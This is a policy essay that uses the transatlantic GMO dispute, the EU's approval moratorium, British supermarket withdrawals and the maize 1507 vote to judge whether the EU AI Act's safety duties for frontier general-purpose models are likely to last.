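# Lessons from the transatlantic GMO dispute for how durable European frontier AI rules will be

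## GMO law, the AI Act and what it means for a rule to last

The transatlantic GMO dispute is a disagreement between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified organisms (GMOs), chiefly crops and the food and animal feed made from them. It began in the late 1990s, when EU governments stopped approving new GM products, including corn varieties that American farmers were already growing. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between governments, and in 2006 they won on their main points. The EU did not appeal, but it did not repeal its GMO laws either. The core of those laws is still in force, though in June 2026 the EU loosened the rules for some gene-edited plants.

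The AI Act puts the EU in a similar position with a different technology. This 2024 law places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The model behind a chatbot is one example. The strictest duties concern safety and apply to the largest models, many of them American. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It is uncertain whether the safety duties, called the frontier AI rules here, will hold under American pressure and industry lobbying. The GMO dispute provides a quarter-century of evidence from a comparable case. How well that evidence applies to AI depends on what the two sets of laws require.

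### What counts as a GM crop

Kenneally and O'Farrell (2025), in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*, define a GMO as any non-human organism whose DNA scientists have modified. This definition covers very different plants. Nearly 40% of GM crops make a bacterial protein that protects them against insects. Others tolerate weedkiller, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. A gene-edited plant may differ from its parent by a single DNA letter among billions. CRISPR, a tool that dates from 2012, made such edits much faster and more accurate. Because the same small changes happen in nature, a laboratory that sequences the plant often cannot tell whether a scientist made them.

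From the 1940s, long before genetic engineering, breeders used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in plants, then bred from the few that turned out useful. This has produced more than 3,400 crop varieties. Some of the mutations rearranged large stretches of the genome, yet EU law does not regulate crops from the established mutation methods as GMOs. The EU's category depends on the technique used, regardless of the size of the genetic change. Gene editing left that category open to challenge, because regulators had to apply different rules to plants that no test could tell apart.

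### Judging the product or judging the process

Under the 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, American regulators assess a GM crop by its characteristics, regardless of how its developer made it. They apply existing food, farm and environmental laws rather than a separate GMO statute. *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes the guiding idea as "substantial equivalence", meaning that if a GM product is substantially the same as its conventional counterpart, the same rules should apply to both. For decades a GM food needed a label only if it differed substantially from that counterpart, for instance by containing an allergen. Congress passed a general disclosure law in 2016, which Kenneally and O'Farrell count as one sign that the American and European systems are growing more alike.

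The EU bases its rules on how a product is made, so it treats the products of biotechnology as different in kind from conventional ones and requires approval before anyone sells them. These rules rest on the precautionary approach, which holds that authorities should impose stricter rules or even a ban where the science is insufficient or inconclusive and there are reasonable grounds for concern. During the dispute, EU officials also defended their caution as a way to build trust among European consumers.

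The EU regulates GMOs mainly through three laws. Directive 2001/18 bars anyone from releasing a GMO into the environment or putting it on the market until authorities have assessed its risks to human health and the environment. Regulation 1829/2003 requires GM food and animal feed to have EU authorisation, which follows a scientific risk assessment by the European Food Safety Authority. Regulation 1830/2003 requires every firm that produces, stores, moves or processes GM products to keep records that trace them from farm to consumer.

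The two regulations also require labels on most food, ingredients and feed from GM sources, even when the modification can no longer be detected. A product needs no label if it contains no more than 0.9% of an approved GMO and the GMO got in by accident. In 2010 the tolerance for GMOs without EU approval was zero. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label.

The two approaches conflicted in the corn trade. American law does not require GM grain to be kept apart from conventional grain, so American farmers and traders mix them. The EU approves GMOs one variety at a time. It had approved one GM corn variety before the halt, but American farmers were also growing others, which could easily end up in a shipload of mixed corn. In practice, exporters could not send any corn. US corn exports to the EU averaged about $300 million a year in the three years before the halt and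 fell to less than a tenth of that during it.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law, before the release of ChatGPT. When public concern about generative AI surged, lawmakers added provisions on general-purpose models to the proposal. According to *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025), these provisions borrow some concepts from the rest of the law but use different institutions. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

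Every provider of such a model has four basic duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
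- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers that release a model openly, with its weights and a free licence, are exempt from the two documentation duties but must still meet the copyright and training-summary duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk".

That term means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from development itself, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical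 infrastructure against cyberattack.

A computing threshold usually decides whether EU law treats a model as posing systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when a provider used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a hundred times the 10^23 that the Commission's guidelines use to identify general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. Kaminski and Selbst cite a 2025 count by Epoch AI, a research group, which found about 20 models above 10^25 and only one above 10^26, the threshold that the Biden administration had chosen in the United States. The number has grown since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to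 updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission's guidance page for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, has since listed the threshold as under review.

The AI Act gives little detail on duties such as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and the Code of Practice supplies much of it. Independent experts wrote the Code, and in August 2025 the Commission and the member states endorsed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means, and the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Code's safety chapter is much more specific than the Act. Commitment 8, for example, asks providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring,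 and assurance) and to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment clause by clause.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to make changes. Under *Article 101* (European Commission), it may fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The article does not oblige the Commission to fine anyone, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The rules apply regardless of where a company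 has its headquarters, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms in scope. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

The most important difference for this comparison is that a GM crop needs permission before it reaches the market, while a general-purpose AI model does not. If the authorities do nothing, the crop stays off the market but the model stays on sale. The AI Act's pre-market conformity checks do not apply to general-purpose models, and a provider can launch one and carry out its own risk assessment. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Act is a precautionary law, and point out that its first article puts the uptake of AI on an equal footing with the protection of health,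 safety and fundamental rights.

### How the EU makes and changes its laws

Most EU laws, including the AI Act, go through the same procedure. Only the Commission can propose a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must then both agree to it. Negotiators from all three bodies usually settle the text in informal talks known as trilogues. The Council mostly decides by qualified majority, a weighted majority of member states. Anyone who wants to weaken or tighten an existing law therefore has to persuade the Commission to propose the change, then get both the Parliament and the Council to agree.

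Lawmakers can clear these high hurdles quickly when they want to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act. The Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems (used in areas such as critical infrastructure or credit scoring) would have started to apply. It postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the articles that contain the duties on general-purpose models and the fines for breaking them. It did affect the Code of Practice, because the Commission can no longer give a code formal legal approval and instead publishes an assessment of whether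 the code is adequate.

The Commission can change some details of the AI Act without a new law, through "delegated acts" that take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The 10^25 threshold is one of those details. By raising it, the Commission could release many models from the safety duties without changing Article 55. Raising it could also be a sensible response to cheaper computing, so outsiders would find it hard to tell the Commission's motive. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the extension, so the first renewal falls in 2029.

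EU laws also differ in form. A directive instructs each member state to pass its own law within set limits, whereas a regulation binds companies and citizens directly. The EU chooses regulations when it wants more uniform rules. GMO law began with directives and added two regulations in 2003, but national governments kept a large role, voting on products and banning them at home. The AI Act is a regulation, and its rules on general-purpose models leave national governments little to administer. They therefore have fewer ways to obstruct those rules, or to defend them if the Commission loses interest.

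### Four layers at which a rule can last or give way

People who say that Europe "held firm" on GMOs and people who say that it "gave way" are often talking about different things. It helps to separate four layers. The text is what the law requires. Scope is which products or companies it covers. Enforcement is whether the responsible authority acts on it. Practice is what firms and markets do, whatever the law requires.

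On paper, the GMO laws have been durable. When the three governments filed their WTO complaint in May 2003, the EU was making its rules stricter. It adopted the new labelling and traceability regulations that year, and they took effect in April 2004. The WTO panel did not require the EU to change its regulatory framework, and many of the strict policies remain more than two decades later.

The scope of EU GMO law has both widened and narrowed. The 2003 regulations extended the labelling rules to animal feed, but not to meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on that feed. The law of June 2026 then eased the treatment of gene-edited plants. A company that sells such a plant may now face much lighter rules, although the older laws remain in force.

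The authorities did not apply EU law on GM crops as written, and so shut the crops out more completely than the text did. In the late 1990s the law provided a route to approval, and companies were using it. A bloc of member states then announced that they would not apply the approval law until stricter labelling and tracing rules took effect. With minor exceptions, the EU approved no GM product between 1998 and 2004. No legislature had enacted this halt, and the EU denied before the WTO panel that it existed. By January 2004, 22 products were awaiting approval. Several governments also banned GM products that the EU as a whole had approved, and some still blocked them in 2010.

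Practice has been stricter than the text of the law in some markets and looser in others. Farmers in the United States planted more than 70 million hectares of GM crops in 2013, against less than 0.1 million in the whole EU. Many American manufacturers decided not to sell GM products in Europe, although no law prohibited them from trying, partly because the labelling rule would have forced them to keep GM and non-GM crops apart from the field to the factory, with separate equipment, storage and shipping. European animal feed traders, by contrast, wanted looser rules. They relied on Argentina, Brazil and the United States for most of their imports, and by 2010 they were complaining of shortages and high prices and asking for higher limits on accidental GM content.

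The same EU laws have therefore had very different results for GM soybeans meant for cattle feed and GM tomatoes meant for supermarkets. The effect of the frontier AI rules could also differ from what their text suggests. Article 55 might stay unchanged until 2030 while a higher threshold exempts most models or the Commission opens few cases. Providers might also keep following the Code of Practice after enforcement slackens, because their customers expect it.

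### Timeline of the GMO dispute

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The EU approved MON810, a GM corn, for cultivation; from October it stopped approving new GM products |
| June 1999 | Start of the moratorium by the WTO panel's later dating |
| 2001 | The EU adopted Directive 2001/18 on the release of GMOs |
| May 2003 | The United States, Canada and Argentina began the WTO case |
| September 2003 | The EU adopted Regulations 1829/2003 and 1830/2003, which took effect in April 2004 |
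| May 2004 | The EU approved Bt-11, a GM corn from the Swiss company Syngenta, and so ended the moratorium |
| November 2006 | WTO members adopted the panel's ruling against the EU; in December the EU announced that it would not appeal |
| January 2008 | The EU's deadline to comply passed; the United States reserved its right to retaliate but held off |
| July 2009 | Canada settled with the EU |
| March 2010 | Argentina settled with the EU |
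| Early 2010 | The EU approved the Amflora potato, only the second GM crop in 12 years that it had cleared for cultivation |
| February 2024 | The European Parliament voted to split gene-edited plants into two categories and deregulate one of them |
| June 2026 | The EU loosened its rules for some gene-edited plants |

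## How public opinion and supermarkets kept GM food out

In 1996 most Europeans with a settled view on GM food accepted it, but by 1999 most opposed it. By then EU governments had also stopped approving new GM products, and the big British supermarkets were taking GM ingredients out of their own-brand food. Campaigners, journalists, shops and many governments all pushed against GM food in those years, but some mattered more than others. The order in which they acted helps to separate their effects, and to judge whether European opinion could protect the frontier AI rules in the same way.

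### Food scares, first shipments and protest

In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate infected beef, after officials had spent years calling beef safe. France had gone through scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood. *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) argues that such scandals led people to think that companies and public authorities sometimes disregard health risks to protect economic or political interests. The scandals had nothing to do with genetic modification, but they left officials with little credibility when they had to vouch for a new kind of food.

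GM crops interested only a fairly small circle until late 1996, when the first GM shipments arrived from the United States and governments were arguing over a GM corn from the Swiss company Novartis. The Independent reported that Greenpeace tried to stop GM soya from entering Britain at Liverpool. In February 1997, news broke that scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how the press went within a day from celebrating a world first to using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three days was writing about eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell thinks such images stay with readers, even though readers do not simply absorb the messages.

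In France, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the early campaign. A farmers' union, the Confédération Paysanne, and anti-globalisation groups joined later. They circulated petitions and standard letters to politicians and food companies, filed lawsuits, and made heavy use of email lists and websites, which were then new. According to Bonny, the campaign also helped rescue Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble, which gave the group a good reason to continue. From 1997 or 1998, journalists increasingly repeated the opponents' arguments. Industry was badly placed to reply. In a late 1999 survey, only 25% of French respondents agreed that companies developing biotechnology products were doing a good job for society, and 51% disagreed.

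The protests were small. A researcher who spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature in 2023 and surveyed six historians of the subject found no demonstration against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Activists won attention in other ways, such as occupying the headquarters of the American seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes. Some destroyed trial plots, often secretly, to make field research more expensive. The destruction contributed to a fall in European field trials from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although the halt in approvals had also given companies less reason to run them.

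### What the surveys measured

The figures people usually quote for this period come from Eurobarometer, the Commission's series of public opinion surveys. Interviewers asked about 1,000 people in each country whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether they wanted to encourage it. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) counted people as opponents if they found GM food risky, useless and morally unacceptable and did not want to encourage it. Supporters found it useful and morally acceptable and wanted to encourage it, whether or not they saw a risk. The report calculated percentages only for people in these two groups, called the "decided public", who made up about half of those interviewed in 2005.

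Opponents of GM food as a percentage of the decided public:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 | 75 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | 52 | 70 |
| United Kingdom | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 | 52 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 | 26 |

Some later accounts give 51% for Britain in 1999, but the survey's own tables give 53%.

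Across the EU, opponents of GM food rose from 39% to 53% of people with a decided view between 1996 and 1999, but in Gaskell's figures they rose only from 20% to 24% of all respondents. Supporters fell from 32% to 21% of all respondents. Support seems to have fallen faster than opposition grew, and many former supporters probably moved to mixed or undecided answers.

Europeans objected to some uses of biotechnology more than others. In 1999 only 13% of the decided public opposed using genetic modification to produce medicines. Respondents were roughly neutral about GM crops but opposed GM food and animal cloning. Gaskell attributes the greater opposition to GM food than to GM crops to worries about food safety and a lack of labels, which left people unable to choose. Campaigners' warnings about the environment apparently mattered less to the wider public.

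### Why the shops mattered

The British frozen-food chain Iceland acted first. In March 1998 it promised that all its own-label food would be free of GM ingredients from May, the farming news site FWi reported in *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998). Many in the food industry had said that nobody could guarantee this for imported soya, but Iceland found suppliers, mainly in the United States, who agreed to keep GM and conventional crops apart. It then took out newspaper advertisements that claimed companies were using consumers as "guinea pigs" and urged readers to lobby their MPs and other supermarkets, according to FWi's *Iceland lobbies against GM foods in newspaper ads* (1998).

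The larger chains waited a year. In March 1999 Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's made the same promise within days of each other. They also formed a consortium with Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and others to find non-GM supplies (FWi, *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food*, 1999). Tesco, the country's biggest retailer, and the food manufacturer Unilever followed at the end of April. By then, according to FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999), every major British supermarket chain favoured GM-free ingredients.

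Tesco acted after a survey in which one in four customers wanted GM products off the shelves. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change. When peers asked how many, the answer was a rather small percentage, but even fewer positively wanted GM food, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?* A shop could therefore please a worried minority and annoy almost nobody. The change also affected few products. The Independent put the number of Tesco own-label products with GM soya or maize at more than 150 out of 20,000, or about 1%. Sainsbury's main burden was checking its products. It reviewed its whole range with more than 1,000 suppliers, according to FWi's *Sainsburys eliminates GM food* (1999).

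Gaskell thinks the chains acted mainly to protect their competitive position and less out of concern for safety. But people in focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

The political halt began before the larger British supermarkets acted, however. Several governments had banned EU-approved GM products in 1997, and new approvals stopped in October 1998, months before those chains moved. When they did, they went against their own government. Tesco and Unilever announced their decision against GM food hours after Jack Cunningham, a cabinet minister, had defended it. By the time a group of member states declared in June 1999 that they would block new approvals, the supermarkets had already shown them that doing so would do them little political harm at home.

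The supermarkets' main effect was to make legal approval nearly useless for selling GM food in shops. Once every large chain refused GM ingredients, a seed company could win approval and still find no large chain willing to stock its product. No European retailer had a reason to lobby for more approvals either. By 2018 the EU had granted 99 approvals for GM plants as food (Ichim, 2020, *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*), but this did not bring GM food into ordinary European shopping. In Britain, opponents had fallen to 37% of the decided public by 2002, almost back to the 1996 level, yet GM food did not return to the shelves in any quantity, presumably because no chain wanted to be the first to take it back.

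Supermarkets resisted GM least where shoppers could not tell it had been used. Meat from animals raised on GM feed needed no label, and in FWi's survey of the chains' progress, *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce*, one chain had no plans to ban GM feed and another was only considering a ban.

### Why shoppers gave up little

Farmers gained from the first GM crops, but shoppers could not see or taste any benefit. Gaskell calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of these products, because people accepted a risk when they saw a benefit. In the 2005 survey, for example, Europeans considered gene therapy risky but supported it anyway.

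One GM product did offer shoppers a benefit, a lower price. In 1996 the British company Zeneca launched a purée made from GM tomatoes in selected Sainsbury's and Safeway stores (Chemistry World, *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves*). The can stated that the tomatoes were genetically modified, and the purée cost about 18% less by weight than the ordinary purée next to it. By the time the stock ran out, the controversy had begun, and the shops did not reorder. This suggests that a lower price could persuade some people to buy labelled GM food before the controversy began. Price was much less persuasive later. In 2005 only 36% of Europeans said they would buy GM food if it were cheaper, compared with 44% if the authorities had approved it and 56% if it were healthier. Gaskell and colleagues warn that the figure for price may be too low, because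 some people may have answered as citizens rather than as consumers.

### How worry faded before the law changed

Europeans' worry about GM food probably fell less after 2005 than the survey percentages suggest. Ichim, who favours looser rules, reports that 63% worried about GM ingredients in food in 2005, 66% in 2010 and only 27% in 2019. But GM ingredients ranked seventh among 14 concerns in 2005, sixth among 17 in 2010 and eighth among 15 in 2019. If people had stopped worrying about GM food in particular, it should have dropped well down the list. A change in the question would explain why the percentage more than halved while the rank hardly moved. In the *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU*, published by the EU's food safety authority (EFSA), for example, people chose what concerned them most from a set list, and even the top answer, pesticide residues, reached only 39%.

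Answers to other survey questions do point to a real decline in attention. The share of Europeans who counted GMOs in farming among their environmental worries fell from 30% in 2002 to 19% in 2011. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025), only 6% mentioned GMOs or biotechnology when asked what worried them about food without being shown a list. Chemical contaminants came up in 28% of answers. But people who no longer think about GM food have not necessarily come to like it. Ichim's figures show support for developing GM food falling from 50% in 1996 to 39% in 1999 and 26% in 2010, when that series of surveys ended.

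The GMO laws therefore outlasted the alarm that had produced them by many years. Public attention had been low for some time when the EU loosened the rules for some gene-edited plants in June 2026, and this may have made the change easier. Europeans had also long distinguished between kinds of genetic modification. In 2010, 55% supported apples with added genes from the same or a closely related species, while 33% supported conventional GM apples. Lawmakers drew a similar line, although gene editing is a different technique from adding genes. GMWatch, a campaign group, attributes the low attention to many people never having heard of gene editing or not knowing what it is. It also points out that worry about GMOs in food varied widely between countries, from 12% in Malta to 45% in Lithuania.

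### Concern about AI, and the use people make of it

Distrust has already helped to produce European AI law: public concern after the release of ChatGPT led lawmakers to add general-purpose models to the AI Act. *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer, 2024) compares AI with GMOs, early aviation and online disinformation. It concludes that distrust tends to accompany the moment when politicians take up a new technology, and that extremely few issues go back to being left alone afterwards. This is a good sign that some AI law will survive. But the paper's model also counts permissive rules as regulation, so it gives no reason to expect that the safety duties will stay strict.

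The GMO surveys suggest that opinion on AI will work differently, because people find AI useful. Few Europeans ever wanted GM food as much as people want AI. The 2023 study of the GM protests, written to draw lessons for AI, noted that over a quarter of the public already used AI daily. When Italy blocked ChatGPT that year over privacy, downloads of VPNs, which let users get around national blocks, rose by 400%.

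People can use a technology and still want strict rules for it. When Gaskell and colleagues asked about GM plants that produce medicines, the most common answer (37%) was to approve them only under tight regulation. Another 25% accepted the usual level of regulation, and 11% rejected the plants under any circumstances. Opinion on AI probably resembles opinion on these plants more than opinion on GM food. The polls in the 2023 study are consistent with this, although they are American and so a weak guide to Europe. About 45% of respondents worried at least somewhat that AI could cause human extinction, and a majority supported a pause in some kinds of AI development. Frequent users worried more than others. Yet fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue.

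Broad but shallow support of this kind would make it awkward for politicians to repeal Article 55 openly. It would do much less to stop the Commission from raising the computing threshold or opening few cases, because hardly any voters would notice. Support could also weaken if a provider withheld a new model from Europe and blamed the rules. Users would notice that loss, whereas shoppers almost never noticed losing anything when GM food was kept out.

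### Who could refuse an AI model?

The closest equivalents to the supermarkets in AI are large companies, public authorities and insurers. A ministry could buy only from providers that follow the Code of Practice. A bank could ask for a model's safety evaluations before building it into its services, and an insurer could charge more to cover a business that uses a model without such evaluations. But they all want AI models or have customers who do, so at most they would prefer one provider to another, whereas the supermarkets could drop GM ingredients altogether and sell almost the same food.

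AI buyers also have different worries. Shoppers in 1999 feared for their own and their families' health, so a shop that removed GM ingredients gave them something they wanted. A bank cares whether a model leaks its data or gives its customers wrong answers, but the frontier AI rules mostly address harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model made easier. Buyers have little commercial reason to pay to protect strangers. They may still ask for compliance with the Code as a convenient sign of a careful supplier, and that could keep some providers complying if enforcement weakened. This would be a much weaker safeguard than a supermarket boycott.

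Campaigns against the AI companies themselves face similar problems. According to the 2023 study, these campaigns were unlikely to stop development because the companies were not depending on near-term profit, AI had too many uses for a boycott to work, and many models were free. Pressure has sometimes changed a company's conduct on a narrower issue. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone video, and Google did not renew the contract.

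An AI accident or attack could change this picture, even if it didn't involve the most powerful models. Mad cow disease hurt GM food because it discredited the officials and companies that called food safe. An AI incident would have a comparable effect if a provider or regulator turned out to have given false assurances. Press coverage alone is poor evidence of such an effect. ChatGPT's release drew much attention without much change in general sentiment, according to the 2023 study. It is unclear whether the AI incidents of 2026 have moved European opinion or votes. The best evidence would be a lasting change in what people support or what large customers agree to buy.

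### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 study examined whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development. Its author disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests, and he was less confident about AI, on which he had spent about ten hours, than about GM crops. He concluded that a pause was possible but unlikely in the short term, mainly because the protesters lacked political allies. Opponents of GM crops had sympathetic politicians in national governments, including Greens, and a wide coalition of consumer, religious, farming and environmental groups.

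Critics of AI were more divided. Some groups that campaign against algorithmic discrimination dismissed fears of extinction, and the study recommended an alliance with artists instead. But under the AI Act, artists have most to gain from the duties on copyright and training data, which are separate from the safety duties, so they could get what they want while the frontier AI rules weaken.

The study also predicted that the AI Act would centralise regulation and leave national governments unable to impose stricter rules on the largest models. The Commission now has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Campaigners could hold up a GM crop by persuading a few sympathetic governments, but those who want tighter control of AI models have to persuade the Commission, or a majority large enough to change the law.

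The study's estimate that the biotechnology industry had lobbied more heavily than the AI industry was doubtful even in 2023. It put biotechnology lobbying in the United States at over $140 million between 1998 and 2003, or roughly $25 million a year. Technology companies were already spending over €97 million a year on lobbying in Europe, across all subjects. If only about a quarter of that went to AI, the AI lobby in Europe alone would have matched the American biotechnology lobby, before adjusting for inflation. According to the study, AI lobbying was also likely to grow quickly, so campaigners should not count on facing a weaker opponent than the biotechnology lobby that lost in the 1990s.

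## Voting rules and what happens when nobody decides

The supermarkets kept GM ingredients out of European shops, but seed companies also needed the EU's approval before they could sell anything. EU governments rarely agreed to refuse that approval. More often they could not agree either way, which had the same effect as a refusal because a GM crop stays off the market until it is approved.

### How the EU authorises a GM crop

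A company that wants European farmers to grow a GM crop applies to the authorities of one member state. They assess the risks and send a report to the Commission, which passes it to the other governments. If a government objects and talks do not settle the matter, the decision moves to EU level. The Commission asks the food safety authority, EFSA, for a scientific opinion and then drafts a decision. GM food and animal feed take a shorter route, in which EFSA has done the risk assessment since 2004 without a national one first (Wüger 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*).

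A committee of officials from all the member states votes on the Commission's draft. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, which under today's rules means at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority either way, a second vote is held. Ministers in the Council used to cast that vote, within three months. In cases that began after a 2011 reform, an appeal committee of member states votes instead. If the second vote also fails to produce a qualified majority, the Commission decides.

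The voting rules formally favour approval when EFSA's opinion is positive, because opponents need a qualified majority to stop the draft. In practice, an application can stall at many points. Wüger notes that the law set no maximum duration for the whole process. Even after the EU had approved a product, the national authority that received the application had to give its written consent.

### How five governments stopped approvals

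In June 1999 EU environment ministers reached a political agreement on a stricter approval law. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg thought it too weak and declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted full rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden issued a milder statement calling for a "thoroughly precautionary approach", according to the Canadian government's *Chronology*. Approvals had stopped eight months earlier, so the five countries' declaration made an existing halt public and set conditions for ending it.

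At the time, the five governments had 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority. GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004) dates the blocking minority to when Belgium and Austria joined them, but the first five already had enough votes to block.

A blocking minority should not have been enough to stop approvals, because the Commission could approve a product itself after a deadlock. At first it seemed willing to do so. BioWorld reported that the Commission responded to the declaration by saying it had "a clear legal obligation" to keep processing applications. The outgoing environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, then tried to move two kinds of GM oilseed rape and a GM fodder beet towards approval, according to edie's *Commission challenges the GMO Moratorium*. Her successor, Margot Wallström, said the standstill had no legal basis.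 But in March 2000 the Commission put off sending three licence requests to the member states, saying companies needed more time to provide clarification (Farmers Weekly's *GM moratorium set for six months* (2000)).

The moratorium therefore depended on the Commission as well as on the five governments. Days after the ministers' declaration, the Council adopted new rules for committee votes. In a statement attached to the minutes, the Commission promised to avoid going against a predominant view among the ministers on sensitive files. The promise was not binding, but the Commission largely acted in line with it for almost five years. National authorities caused further delay by repeatedly asking applicants for more information, and some withheld the final written consent for products that had passed every earlier stage.

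The conditions for ending the moratorium also changed. The US trade representative's *Timeline for WTO Case on Biotechnology* (2006), an account by one party to the dispute, records several changes. When the Commission proposed the labelling and tracing rules in July 2001, it assured Washington that it would lift the moratorium within weeks. That October, eight governments insisted that the rules had to be in force first. In October 2002, Wallström said she had "stopped guessing" when the moratorium would end. In December, when the Council had agreed its position on the rules, Denmark wanted the moratorium to continue until the EU also had a law on liability for environmental damage.

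The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved Bt-11 sweet corn alone after both the committee and the Council failed to reach a decision, as Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends*. The law had allowed the Commission to do this all along. The new labelling rules had taken effect the month before. Wüger wrote in 2006 that the Commission had issued every approval since 2003, because the Council still regularly failed to find a majority.

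### Maize 1507

The Commission went on to use this power regularly for imports, but it was far more reluctant to let European farmers grow GM crops. Its handling of maize 1507 shows how long it could avoid a decision. The plant makes a protein that kills the corn borer, an insect pest, and tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. The American seed company Pioneer, part of DuPont, applied in Spain in July 2001 for approval to grow it. The Spanish authority found no evidence of risk, but other governments objected. EFSA gave favourable opinions in 2005, 2006 and 2008. Pioneer went to court in 2007 because the Commission had not put the application to a vote. The Commission finally held the vote in February 2009, and the committee reached no qualified majority for or against.

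EU law then required the Commission to send its draft to the Council "without delay". It did not, and Pioneer sued again in 2010. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013) rejected the Commission's reasons for the delay. The Commission said it needed time to consider its options and to make sure that a simple majority of ministers did not reject the draft, and that it did not want to prejudge political talks on GM cultivation. The judges answered that ministers could stop the draft only by a qualified majority, and that if they were deadlocked the Commission had to adopt it. They also pointed out that the Commission had approved another GM crop, the Amflora potato, in March 2010 while preparing those talks. They added that it could not keep asking EFSA for new opinions to put off the vote. The law allowed 120 days for a decision, not counting time spent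 waiting for scientific advice. Even by the Commission's own count, that deadline had passed in March 2007.

The ruling obliged the Commission to take the next step in the procedure, which it did in November 2013. The ruling did not approve the maize, and the only penalty was an order to pay the legal costs.

Ministers considered the maize on 11 February 2014. Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014) lists each country's position. Nineteen governments with 210 votes opposed the maize, but rejection needed 260 of the 352 votes. Only Spain, Estonia, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom supported it. Germany, Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic abstained. Germany had 29 votes and the other three had 12 each, so ministers would have rejected the maize if Germany and any two of the others had voted against it.

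A Green member of the European Parliament told the German broadcaster DW that an abstention in such a vote is really a yes, and that the EU's newer, population-based voting rules would have blocked the maize. The second claim seems to be wrong. In CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017), Alan Matthews recalculated the result under those rules and found that the opponents would still have fallen short.

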